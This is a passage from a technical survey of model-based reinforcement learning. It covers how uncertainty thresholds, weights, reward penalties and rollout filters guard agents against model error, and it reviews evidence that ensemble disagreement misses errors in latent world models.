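Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, applied Infoprop-Dyna to the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that turns partly by gyroscopic effects. They trained without a physics simulator. The robot drove on a fixed track and sent its data to a workstation, and a computing cluster retrained the model and the policy. The robot's sensors give only estimates of its state, so the model took a short history of those estimates and the control inputs. The agent also observed the next 30 points of the track, which the method computed exactly from the predicted position and the known track.

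For the first minute of data, a person steered the robot with a joystick through an existing model-predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after 11.

| | Existing controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.15 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Top speed | 0.33 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

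The learned policy took fast corners by letting the wheel slip in a controlled way, a contact effect that is hard to reproduce in a physics-based simulator. The result shows that long imagined rollouts can be accurate enough for a fast and unstable machine. However, it comes from a single training run, compared with a controller that was not designed for racing. Subhasish and colleagues did not run the same loop with ordinary rollouts, so the experiment does not show how much the stopping rules contributed.

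### The threshold as a safety limit

In the methods described so far, crossing the threshold only ends the rollout. Two methods from 2026 use the same threshold to restrict what the agent does in the real environment.

Dyna-style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning (Dyna-SAuR), by Eisele and colleagues, trains a second policy as a safety filter. In each state the filter divides the possible actions with a plane, and if the agent's action is on the forbidden side, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The designer supplies an initial dataset and a definition of failure, such as a walking robot falling over. Training then alternates between the two policies.

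1. The model trains on all real data so far.
2. The filter trains entirely in imagined rollouts until it passes an evaluation.
3. The control policy trains with its actions passing through the filter, on imagined and real data, and the new real transitions go back to the model.

At every imagined step the filter receives the reward

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the state is safe and } \mathbb H\le\lambda_1\\[2pt] -\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

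and the rollout ends at the first negative reward. Entering a region where the model is unreliable costs the filter exactly as much as a fall. If the penalty comes after *T* successful steps, the total discounted reward is (1 − 2γ^*T*)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a failure after 100 steps gives 26.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, so the filter's critic also provides a lower bound on the expected time to failure. A small extra penalty on forbidding many actions keeps the filter from blocking more than it must.

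Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a version of CartPole with a distant goal and on the MuJoCo walker, with 10 runs each. It had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than two established safe-learning methods, PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL, and than Infoprop-Dyna, which has no safety mechanism. No Dyna-SAuR run on CartPole had more than one failure. Dyna-SAuR earned the highest returns of the safe methods on CartPole and matched PPO-Lagrangian on the walker, but Infoprop-Dyna earned more than all of them on both tasks. The ablations changed the filter's design but kept the uncertainty limit in place, so it is unknown how much the limit itself contributed to the improvement.

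The limit also keeps the robot from gathering new data far from what the model already covers. On CartPole, the trusted region still spread from the initial data to the distant goal over successive rounds. On the walker, which has 17 state variables, the region grew less, and returns stopped improving, though at a good level. Eisele and colleagues list this slow growth in large state spaces as a limitation.

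Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, dispense with a trained filter and plan at every real step. Their method, UPSi, looks for the smallest change to the agent's action that allows a safe plan over the next few steps. The whole plan must stay within the safety constraints, end in a set of states where the system can remain safe, and satisfy

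$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_i\ge c$$

where *Kᵢ* is Infoprop's *K* for state dimension *i*, *n* is the number of dimensions and *c* is the chosen limit. *K* lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to set a threshold on than an entropy in bits. It also falls to nearly 0 whenever disagreement far exceeds the noise, so it does not have the reversal that the entropy allows. The average brings a different risk. For a drone with 12 state variables, one completely unknown variable and eleven perfectly known ones still give 0.92. Infoprop's separate limits would stop at the one bad variable.

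UPSi has a theorem that its predicted tubes of possible states contain every state the real system can reach, provided that the plan stays in the trusted region and the model meets Infoprop's assumptions there. In 100,000 simulated CartPole runs, with the noise limit and smoothness constants assumed known, the real states always stayed inside the tubes. The version used inside MBPO has a simpler tube and drops some safety margins, so the formal guarantee no longer applies.

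In eight runs each on a pendulum, CartPole and a simulated drone, UPSi earned returns similar to those of MBPO and SAC. It broke the safety constraints less often than XMPSC, an earlier neural-network filter with no limit on uncertainty, and the difference was larger on CartPole and the drone than on the pendulum. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues suggest that model exploitation matters more in larger state spaces. This comparison comes closer to testing the threshold than Dyna-SAuR's does, although the two filters also compute their predictions differently. UPSi's optimisation converges slowly, and it will have to run in real time before it can work on hardware.

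## Down-weighting or penalising uncertain data instead of discarding it

A mask either keeps an imagined transition or discards it. With a threshold of 9, a transition with an uncertainty score of 8.9 counts as much as a real one, while one with a score of 9.1 is ignored, although the model is about equally reliable for both. Softer rules gradually lower a transition's weight or reward as its uncertainty rises. Weights and reward penalties differ most where the agent has no real data.

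### A mask as a weight of zero or one

With a target *y* = *r* + γ*Q(s',a')* and a weight *wᵢ* for each transition, the critic's training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i w_i\,\big(y_i-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$$

A binary mask is the special case in which *wᵢ* = *M(sᵢ,aᵢ)*, so each weight is either 0 or 1.

Suppose that, for one state-action pair, the buffers hold one real transition with a target of 10 and nine imagined ones whose targets are 20 because the model is wrong there. A critic that can set each pair's value separately settles at the weighted average of these targets.

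| Weight on imagined data | Value learned | Value learned without the real transition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 18.2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 14.7 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | None |

Giving uncertain model data a small weight helps where the agent also has real data. Without real data, the critic still ends up at the model's value of 20, only more slowly. Because a neural network does not set each value separately, a small weight also lets nearby, better-supported state-action pairs influence the result more. Only a weight of zero removes the model's error completely, but it leaves the critic with no target where there is no real data.

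### Weighting estimates by their variance

Statisticians combine several noisy estimates of one quantity by weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, applied this to the critic's targets. Their method, STEVE, trains the critic on real transitions and uses the model only to compute better targets. Starting from the real next state, it rolls the model forward and computes one target for each rollout length *i* up to a maximum *H*:

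$$T_i=r+\sum_{j=1}^{i}\gamma^{j}\,\hat r_j+\gamma^{\,i+1}Q(s'_i,a'_i)$$

Here *r̂*ⱼ is the model's predicted reward at step *j*, and *s'ᵢ* is the state after *i* model steps. The formula leaves out the possibility that the episode ends. At *i* = 0 it gives the ordinary target. Longer rollouts depend more on the model and less on the critic.

STEVE keeps four dynamics models, four reward models and four critics, so it can compute 64 versions of each *Tᵢ*. It takes their mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² and combines the lengths:

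$$T=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose the three estimates are as follows.

| Model steps | Mean | Variance | 1/variance | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 0.0625 | 5% |

The combined target is 15.75/1.3125 = 12. A plain average would give 14, and a mask that rejected estimates with variance above 5 would give 11. If the three errors are independent, the variance of the combined target is 0.76, lower than that of any single estimate.

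The expected squared error of a target is its variance plus the square of its bias. Buckman and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate the bias, so they minimised the variance alone. This makes STEVE vulnerable to errors that all the networks share. If the networks' estimates for the longest rollout had averaged 20, with a variance of 0.1, that rollout would have received 89% of the weight and the target would have been 19.1.

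One test used a toy chain of 100 states and a model that jumped to a random state 10% of the time. Always using the longest rollout made the values diverge, while STEVE reached the correct values about twice as fast as learning without a model. On simulated robots, STEVE matched or beat both DDPG, the model-free algorithm it builds on, and a method with a fixed rollout length. On Humanoid, variants that weighted the rollout lengths equally or by a fixed decay learned quickly at first, but plain DDPG later overtook them. Each variant had only two runs, but this is fairly direct evidence that adapting the weights matters.

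On most tasks, STEVE gave about half the weight to targets that used the model. It cut that weight to nearly zero almost immediately on Humanoid, yet Humanoid was one of the tasks where it improved most on DDPG. Part of its advantage there may come from its four critics, but no ablation tested this by keeping the critics and removing the model.

### Weighting imagined transitions by confidence

*WIMLE* weights the transitions in a Dyna loop. Its model is a network that takes a state, an action and a vector of random numbers, and outputs one possible next state and reward. For each recorded transition, training draws several random vectors and adjusts the network only for the one whose output is closest to what happened. The network can therefore learn distinct outcomes from nearly the same state, such as a robot's foot sometimes gripping and sometimes slipping. A network that outputs a bell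 curve would predict an average of the two, which never occurs.

Seven such networks with four random vectors each give 28 predictions per state-action pair. The uncertainty σ is their standard deviation, averaged over the reward and the state variables, and the weight is

$$w(s,a)=\frac{1}{1+\sigma(s,a)}$$

A σ of 0 gives a weight of 1, a σ of 1 gives 0.5, and a σ of 9 gives 0.1. Real transitions always have a weight of 1. Inverse-variance weights would fall much faster, since they depend on σ². The score also includes the environment's own randomness, so WIMLE gives less weight to noisy transitions even if its model is perfect.

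*WIMLE* supports the rule with two proofs. The first shows that positive weights do not change the values the critic converges to. The second shows that inverse-variance weights give the most precise estimate for a critic that is linear in its inputs. Both proofs assume targets that are correct on average, so they don't cover a model that is systematically wrong. The first also assumes that the weight depends only on the state and action, whereas WIMLE gives real and imagined data different weights at the same pair. This moves the result towards the real data, as in the table above, which is probably more useful than leaving it unchanged.

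The evaluation covered 40 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, MyoSuite (simulated muscles and joints) and HumanoidBench, with 1 million real steps and 10 runs per task. These are the scores on the hardest Control Suite tasks, which use a simulated dog and humanoid. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, and the maximum is 1.

| Method | 200,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps |
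|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.069 |
| TD-MPC2 (plans in a latent world model) | 0.058 | 0.302 | 0.527 |
| SimbaV2 (model-free) | 0.200 | 0.601 | 0.808 |
| BRO (model-free) | 0.290 | 0.355 | 0.864 |
| WIMLE | 0.389 | 0.803 | 0.897 |

WIMLE's lead was large at 500,000 steps but small by the end of training. It solved 8 of the 14 HumanoidBench tasks, compared with 5 for SimbaV2 and 4 for BRO, and matched the best methods on MyoSuite.

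These results come from a new kind of model and a strong modern critic as well as the weights. In an ablation on the Humanoid-run task, with five runs, an agent with all weights fixed at 1 learned more slowly, and early in training it could do worse than the same agent with no model. With the weights, returns improved as rollouts grew from one step to six and held up at eight. Replacing the model with Gaussian networks while keeping the weights reduced performance significantly, so the weights need a model whose uncertainty is informative. During a brief warm-up, when the data most need filtering, the weights could be high because the networks had not yet learned to reflect their own uncertainty.

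*WIMLE* reports that Infoprop's rollouts, which end at an uncertainty limit, were not competitive on Humanoid-run, but the two methods also differ in their models and critics. *WIMLE*'s ablations do not include a direct test, which would use the same σ as a threshold in the same agent, so it remains open whether weighting beats a hard cut.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

A weight changes how strongly a transition affects the critic, while a penalty changes the value the critic learns from it. In the earlier example without real data, any weight above zero led to the wrong value of 20. Subtracting 12 from the reward would lower the learned value to 8.

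Penalising uncertain data matters most in offline learning. M2AC deducts only a small penalty and MACURA none, but both work online, where real transitions eventually correct the model's errors. Offline, the dataset is fixed and overestimates can persist until someone deploys the policy, so methods usually assume the worst where the model is uncertain, an approach called pessimism.

*MOPO* trains the agent on the penalised reward

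$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where *u* is the uncertainty score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The justification resembles Pan and colleagues' proof and uses similar hybrid rollouts.

1. Let hybrid *j* follow the model for *j* steps and the real environment afterwards. Hybrid 0 is the real environment, and as *j* grows the hybrid approaches a rollout entirely in the model.
2. Hybrids *j* and *j*+1 differ in a single prediction. Their returns therefore differ by γ^(*j*+1) times the gap between the policy's real value at the predicted next state and at the true one, averaged over outcomes.
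3. As in Pan and colleagues' proof, this gap is at most 2*r*_max/(1−γ) times the total variation distance between the model and reality.
4. Adding up all these differences limits how far the model can overstate the return. If *u* is never smaller than the true distance, and λ = 2γ*r*_max/(1−γ), the penalised return in the model never exceeds the real return.

At γ = 0.99 and *r*_max = 1, this λ is 198. The benchmark experiments used values between 0.5 and 5, and *u* was the largest predicted standard deviation, which does not bound the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the score in such methods as ensemble disagreement, but *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) calls it "max aleatoric". *MOPO* tested both ensemble disagreement and the predicted standard deviation. They performed about equally on two standard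 datasets, but the predicted standard deviation did better on two tasks that required new behaviour.

In one of those tasks, the data showed a HalfCheetah running, and the new reward included jumping as well. The penalised agent scored 4,017, more than twice the return of the best recorded episode. Without the penalty, the average return was −981 and varied greatly between runs. On an ordinary HalfCheetah dataset, however, removing the penalty left the average return unchanged at about 6,400. The penalty mattered most when the policy had to go beyond the recorded data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the same kind of penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

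### Ending in a low-reward state

In MOReL, the lowest-reward state to which every unknown pair leads is called HALT. Kidambi and colleagues count a pair as unknown when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold:

$$s'=\begin{cases}\text{HALT} & \text{if } \max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\rVert>\text{threshold}\\ \text{the model's prediction} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In MOReL, every step in the HALT state gives a reward of −κ, so the return from that point is −κ/(1−γ), which is the worst possible value if κ equals the largest reward. A hard-stop mask ends the rollout at the same point but uses the critic to estimate the remaining return.

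Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can take a familiar route that gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a discounted return of 90. The model predicts that another route gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 100, but it is uncertain about the first two steps.

| Rule | Value of the uncertain route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 | Uncertain |
| Penalty of 2 per uncertain step | 96.0 | Uncertain |
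| Penalty of 10 per uncertain step | 80.1 | Familiar |
| HALT with κ = 1 | −98 | Familiar |

*MOPO* describes this difference as a possible advantage of a soft penalty, because the agent can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. HALT protects the agent better if the model is wrong about those two steps, but the agent loses 10 if the model is right.

On D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 over twelve datasets and MOPO 36.6, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. This does not show that a hard rule is better than a soft one, because Kidambi and colleagues took MOPO's scores from the MOPO paper and the two methods train their policies with different algorithms. Their comparison with an agent that used the model without any safeguard is more informative. That agent at first matched some model-free offline methods, but on three of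 the four robots its performance could then degrade quickly. With HALT, learning was nearly steady, and the return in the model never substantially exceeded the real return.

### The price of pessimism

MOReL also lost return in experiments when the best behaviour lay outside the data, as its bound predicts. With data from a partly trained policy, it scored 3,663 on Ant and 3,642 on Hopper. With the same amount of data from an untrained policy, it scored 1,001 on Ant and 2,354 on Hopper. Kidambi and colleagues, who ran these experiments, also proved that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from such data loses nearly as much as their bound for MOReL allows.

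Under MOPO's theorem, the learned policy earns at least as much as any other policy, minus 2λ times the total discounted uncertainty that the other policy meets in the model. A policy that imitates the data should meet little uncertainty, so MOPO should do at least roughly as well as imitation. But on the Hopper dataset that includes a million expert transitions, MOPO scored 23.7, while copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56.0, though with a wide spread between runs. Either the uncertainty score or the policy training must have failed there. The penalty was still worthwhile overall, since MOPO had a higher average score than MBPO on the other eleven datasets.

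### When a perfect model makes things worse

If penalties work by protecting the agent from model errors, a perfect model should need no penalty and give the best results. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The tasks are deterministic, so all the usual uncertainty penalties become zero, and methods that differ only in their penalties become identical. The table gives average D4RL scores over six runs for MOBILE, the strongest penalty-based method in the comparison, and RAVL, the method the paper introduces.

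| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

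When the penalty-based methods used the true dynamics, their performance collapsed on Walker2d and on most of the Hopper data, but fell much less on HalfCheetah. Model error cannot have caused these drops, because the true dynamics have none.

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to short rollouts. A rollout of *k* steps from a recorded state ends in a state *s*ₖ. The critic uses the value of *s*ₖ in the target for the previous step, but the rollout contains no transition that starts from *s*ₖ. If the agent can reach a state only on the last step of a rollout, whatever its policy, the critic never trains on that state, and the paper calls it edge-of-reach.

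The critic's estimate for an edge-of-reach state can be arbitrarily wrong, and the error spreads to earlier states. In a five-step rollout with γ = 0.99, an error of 100 at the final state becomes an error of 99 one step earlier and about 95 at the start. The policy then favours the states whose values the critic overestimates. Because the critic is a network, raising its estimate just before the edge can also raise its estimate at the edge, which makes the next target even higher. In an unpenalised agent with a learned model, the critic's estimates on Walker2d passed 10 billion. Rewards in the model averaged about 4 per step, as in the real environment, which implies a value of only about 400.

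They confirmed the explanation in a small environment where a point moves around a plane and the agent trains on ten-step rollouts of the true dynamics. Performance improved for about 25 epochs, but then the policy began to head for edge-of-reach states and eventually ignored the reward altogether. Supplying the correct values at only these states, which made up 0.4% of the states the agent sampled, solved the problem completely.

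On this account, uncertainty penalties work partly by accident. The model is usually most uncertain far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states tend to lie, so penalising uncertainty also keeps the policy away from those states. The supporting evidence is modest, with correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and the critics' disagreement on three datasets.

RAVL drops the penalty on the model's uncertainty and makes the critic pessimistic instead. It trains *N* critics, usually ten, and each uses the lowest estimate among them in its target:

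$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q^i\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Suppose three critics estimate 99, 100 and 101 at a state they have trained on, and 50, 80 and 120 at an edge-of-reach state. The targets use the lowest estimates, 99 and 50, so the correction is large only where the critics lack data. RAVL also includes a term that keeps the critics diverse.

RAVL largely matched the best methods using a learned model and no penalty. This is stronger evidence than the correlations are that the penalties were mainly correcting the critic on these datasets. RAVL also kept working with the true dynamics, although Sims and colleagues retuned its diversity setting for that test. They acknowledge that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, so model errors may matter more elsewhere. On an image-based version of D4RL, they kept a model-uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL because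 it improved the results.

Masks create similar states, whose values the critic uses without training on any imagined transitions that start from them. When MACURA rejects a transition, the state where the model became uncertain has already entered the buffer as the next state of the previous transition. In online learning, new real transitions should limit the resulting errors, though Sims and colleagues tested only offline learning. An offline agent needs another way to keep its value estimates cautious where the mask ends a rollout. Lyu and colleagues' offline agent used BCQ, which already restricts it to actions like those in the data.

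## Masks in latent world models

The masks described so far apply to predictions of physical quantities, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. An agent that sees through a camera does not have these quantities to predict, so it usually learns a latent world model, which compresses each image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. Ensemble disagreement can score these predictions too, but several experiments from 2026 suggest that it tracks their true error less closely, especially late in a rollout.

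### How a Dreamer agent imagines

The best-known agent of this type is DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. It uses a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), whose latent state has two parts. The first, *h*ₜ, is a memory that a recurrent network updates at every step. The second, *z*ₜ, is a random sample that describes the current moment. When an image arrives, the model draws *z*ₜ from the posterior, a distribution that depends on both the memory and the image. During imagination there is no image, so the model draws *z*ₜ from the prior, which depends on the memory alone. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the image during training.

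A rollout starts from the latent state of a real moment and normally runs for 15 steps. The policy trains entirely on such rollouts. The training target at each step is the λ-return:

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1})+\lambda R_{t+1}\big],\qquad R_H=V(s_H)$$

Here *s*ₜ is both parts of the latent state, *V* is the critic's estimate of a state's value, *H* is the last step, and λ sets how much the target relies on later imagined steps instead of the critic. With λ = 0.95 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, an error of 1 in the reward ten steps ahead changes the current target by 0.54. Since every target depends on the steps after it, a mask cannot delete single transitions from the middle of a rollout the way M2AC does.

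The uncertainty score has to be computed from the latent state because an imagined step contains nothing else. The agent could decode an image at every step, but this would take extra computation, and pixels are a poor measure of physical error because a change in lighting alters every pixel without affecting motion. DreamerV3 also has only one model, so measuring disagreement requires a separate set of networks.

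### A filter for whole rollouts

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds such an ensemble to DreamerV3. Its five small networks each have two hidden layers and learn to predict the encoder's output for the next image from the current latent state and action. The score *u* is the variance of their predictions, the simplest of the ensemble scores described earlier. Predicting the next *h* or *z* instead worked less well. The filter acts after the agent has imagined a full batch of rollouts.

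1. For each imagination step *t*, it computes the mean and variance of the scores in the batch and uses them to update a running mean μₜ and a running variance σₜ². Each update keeps 99.5% of the old value.
2. It flags a state at step *t* if its score exceeds μₜ + βσₜ, with β = 2.
3. It discards the whole rollout if the fraction of flagged states is at least τ = 0.25, which means four or more of 15.
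4. The policy and critic train on the remaining rollouts.

Each step has its own statistics because disagreement normally rises as a rollout moves away from the real state where it began. Suppose the running mean is 1 at the first step and 3 at the last, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6. A score of 2 is above the limit of 1.4 at the first step but below the limit of 4.2 at the last. With a single limit for all steps, the filter would mostly flag late states, including those in useful rollouts that had reached unfamiliar states.

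The filter is lenient. If the scores at each step were normally distributed, it would flag 2.3% of states. It drops a rollout only after four flags, so it could discard at most 8.5% of rollouts, and only if every flagged rollout had exactly four flags. Real scores may have more extreme values, which would raise this limit.

The filter also has a milder form of the weakness in M2AC's ranking. Its limits come from the scores of roughly the last 200 updates, so if the model has been equally bad on all recent rollouts, the filter keeps nearly all of them. Unlike a ranking within one batch, it can still react to a sudden rise in disagreement.

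Liu and colleagues use the same score a second time, as an exploration bonus. During imagination the policy receives the reward

$$r_t=r^{e}_t+w_i\,u(s_t,a_t)$$

where *r*ᵉₜ is the predicted task reward and *w*ᵢ sets the size of the bonus. This is the reverse of MOPO's penalty. The policy learns to seek states where the five networks disagree, the agent then collects real data there, and the disagreement and the bonus both shrink. Random events should not attract the policy for long, because with enough data the networks learn to predict the same average outcome. Since up to three flagged states are allowed, a rollout can pass briefly through uncertain territory and still count towards training.

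### Results on driving, control and games

The main test was highway driving in CARLA, a driving simulator, after 100,000 training steps. All results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Episode reward | Distance (m) | Crash intensity (lower is better) | Average braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 375 | 391 | 2,449 | 1.29% |
| HarmonyDream (a DreamerV3 variant) | 413 | 426 | 3,128 | 0.87% |
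| Liu and colleagues | 476 | 502 | 3,064 | 0.42% |

The new agent earned 27% more reward than DreamerV3 and drove 28% farther, but its crash intensity was 25% worse. If crash intensity adds up over an episode, the two agents crashed about equally hard per metre (6.1 and 6.3), so the new agent drove farther but no more safely. The bonus may have contributed, since it rewards the car for entering unfamiliar situations.

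Liu and colleagues chose six DeepMind Control Suite tasks on which DreamerV3 does much worse from images than from joint angles. Their agent averaged 608 after a million steps, against 457 for DreamerV3 and 542 for HarmonyDream, the best of the other methods. It scored highest on four tasks. Its largest gain over DreamerV3 was 356 points on Finger Spin, but the model-free DrQ-v2 did better on that task (847 against 757). MuDreamer, another variant of DreamerV3, scored highest on Quadruped Run.

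They also selected five Atari games on which DreamerV3 struggles, and their agent had the best score on four. On Road Runner it scored 19,442 against DreamerV3's 9,972. The exception was Gopher, where it scored 3,122, compared with 2,977 for DreamerV3 and 4,479 for HarmonyDream. In MemoryMaze, where an agent must remember the layout of a maze, it beat its competitors on both maze sizes.

Choosing tasks where the baseline is weak is a sensible way to look for a benefit, but it makes the average gain larger than on the full benchmarks. The comparisons also measure the filter and the bonus together, though an ablation on CARLA separates them. The filter and the bonus each beat DreamerV3 on their own, and the combination did best. This is good evidence that the filter helps on this task, but Liu and colleagues did not compare it with a filter that drops rollouts at random, and they kept β and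 τ fixed.

In further tests on CARLA, computing the score with five networks worked better than with three, but seven or ten did no better than five. Training each network on its own resample of the data made little difference. Computing statistics separately for each step gave higher returns than pooling them across steps, which supports the reasoning behind the moving limit.

### Disagreement that fades while the error grows

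The filter assumes that disagreement stays high once a rollout has gone wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested this assumption in an RSSM, and they list Liu's method among those that depend on it. They trained Dreamer agents on four DeepMind Control tasks (Cartpole, Cheetah, Hopper and Walker), with five runs of a million steps on each. They tested one version of the model with a Gaussian *z* and one with a categorical *z*, as in DreamerV3. They used five additional networks to predict the next latent state and measured disagreement with the pairwise GJS divergence that MACURA uses.

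To measure the true error, they trained another decoder to read the robot's body positions from the latent state. Adding this decoder had almost no effect on the agents' returns. For each run, they took the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. From each state, they imagined ten 50-step rollouts, replayed the same actions in the simulator, and compared the predicted and simulated body positions.

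| Starting state | Disagreement along the rollout | True error along the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Low and stable | Grew |
| Unfamiliar | High at first, then fell quickly to the familiar level | Grew |

Both versions of the model behaved this way. When the model received a real image at each step, its predictions stayed accurate starting from familiar states and improved starting from unfamiliar ones. The predicted rewards had the same problem as the positions. In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per run, the model systematically predicted more reward than the replayed actions earned, but its reward predictions were accurate when it received real images.

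Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region of the latent space towards which imagined states drift. Most of the training data come from a few common behaviours, such as steady running. From an unusual state, the model predicts a slightly more common one, and after several steps it predicts ordinary running, whatever the real robot would be doing. The networks' predictions agree there because the training data contain so much running. If common behaviours also earn high reward, the imagined return will be too high.

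In a two-dimensional plot, rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the dominant flow of the training data. By contrast, when an Infoprop-style ensemble trained on HalfCheetah's joint angles started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its members disagreed strongly, so a threshold on disagreement could have caught those predictions.

Berger and colleagues present these qualitative plots as observations, without a formal description of the attractor. They hypothesize that it comes from the way an RSSM learns its latent state, which would mean that a better uncertainty score could not fix it.

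Two features of the experiment may also exaggerate the effect. The unfamiliar states were the ones with the highest scores, and when a score is partly noise, the highest values tend to fall when measured again. More importantly, the simulator replayed the imagined actions without feedback. A policy receiving feedback could correct a robot that starts to tip, but a replayed sequence cannot, so a small initial difference can end in a fall even if the model is good. Some of the excess reward may therefore come from the replay. The main finding for familiar starts remains: the error grew, but disagreement did not rise with it.

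Liu and colleagues found that average disagreement rose along the rollout on all four of their benchmarks, which looks like the opposite result. This may be because their bonus trains the policy to steer imagined rollouts towards disagreement. The average can also rise without the score identifying which rollouts are wrong, which a filter with separate limits for each step needs it to do.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured how well disagreement tracks error in a different kind of latent model, which predicts the output of a frozen image encoder. The task was to push a T-shaped block across a table. At the first imagined step, the rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the block's position was 0.56. It fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step, although disagreement kept growing for 50 steps and showed no sign of an attractor. They used only three networks,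 with far less training than the published model.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports a similar weakness. Disagreement among five predictors on top of a frozen encoder ranked their errors well when the actions came from a task policy (correlation 0.68), but hardly at all when the actions were random (0.03). The predictors' imagined states moved towards the training data, though the evidence did not establish the full attractor pattern. In two other latent models, the correlations over five steps were 0.78 and 0.42. The link between disagreement and error evidently varies widely between architectures, and the attractor is one of several things that can weaken it.

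### Errors that the latent state hides

Disagreement can also miss an error because the latent state has lost the information that would reveal it. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, studied this in CARLA with a single trained RSSM. Their agent plans by imagining many action sequences for 12 to 15 steps and choosing the best, rather than learning a policy in imagination. It gives a small bonus to sequences on which five prediction heads disagree.

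They trained a classifier to detect obstacles in the latent state and tested it on 100 driving sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a random sequence with an obstacle scores higher than a random one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Latent state | AUC of the obstacle classifier |
|---|---|
| With the real image | 0.85 |
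| After 1 imagined step | 0.79 |
| After 5 imagined steps | 0.77 |
| After 15 imagined steps | 0.71 |

The model gradually lost information about the obstacle. The planner avoided all 28 obstacles when the simulator gave it their coordinates, but it avoided none of nine without the coordinates. As an obstacle detector, the heads' disagreement had an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15.

That last result is weaker evidence against masks than it first appears, because a mask has to detect wrong predictions, and the model may predict a sequence with an obstacle correctly. If it had predicted obstacles perfectly, disagreement should have been near chance at finding them. Kwon and colleagues did not compare disagreement with prediction error. They also acknowledge that part of the classifier's decline may come from applying it to imagined states after training it only on states with real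 images.

Even so, their explanation is plausible. Once the latent state no longer contains the obstacle, all five heads receive the input for an empty road and make the same correct predictions for it. Adding more networks would not help, because they would receive the same input.

Khan and Šiljak found a clearer case by changing the physics. They let the pushed block slide on a slippery floor and made one-step predictions from real images. The error in the block's predicted position rose 2.8-fold, while disagreement fell by 23%. Changing the lighting but not the physics raised disagreement by 13%. Their predictors received three successive images, enough to see the block sliding, but removing the block's motion from those images hardly changed the predictions. The training data had contained only one level of friction, so the networks could fit it without using the motion.

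An agent that keeps learning would eventually collect data on the slippery floor and retrain its model. Until then, a mask based on this score would accept the bad predictions.

### Where in the rollout a filter should act

The evidence for per-step filters is strongest at the first few steps. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 210 tasks and found that they could anticipate its false predictions from simple signals of thin data coverage. *Biased Dreams* also describes disagreement as informative about single steps, and its unfamiliar states began with high disagreement scores. A filter can catch a rollout that starts in an unfamiliar state if it acts on these early scores.

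In this invented example, a walking robot has tipped by 8 degrees, which is rare in the model's training data. The tilt actually grows by half at every step, but the model, trained mostly on upright walking, predicts that it halves. The uncertainty score for each prediction equals the tilt at which that prediction starts.

| Step | Real tilt | Imagined tilt | Error | Score |
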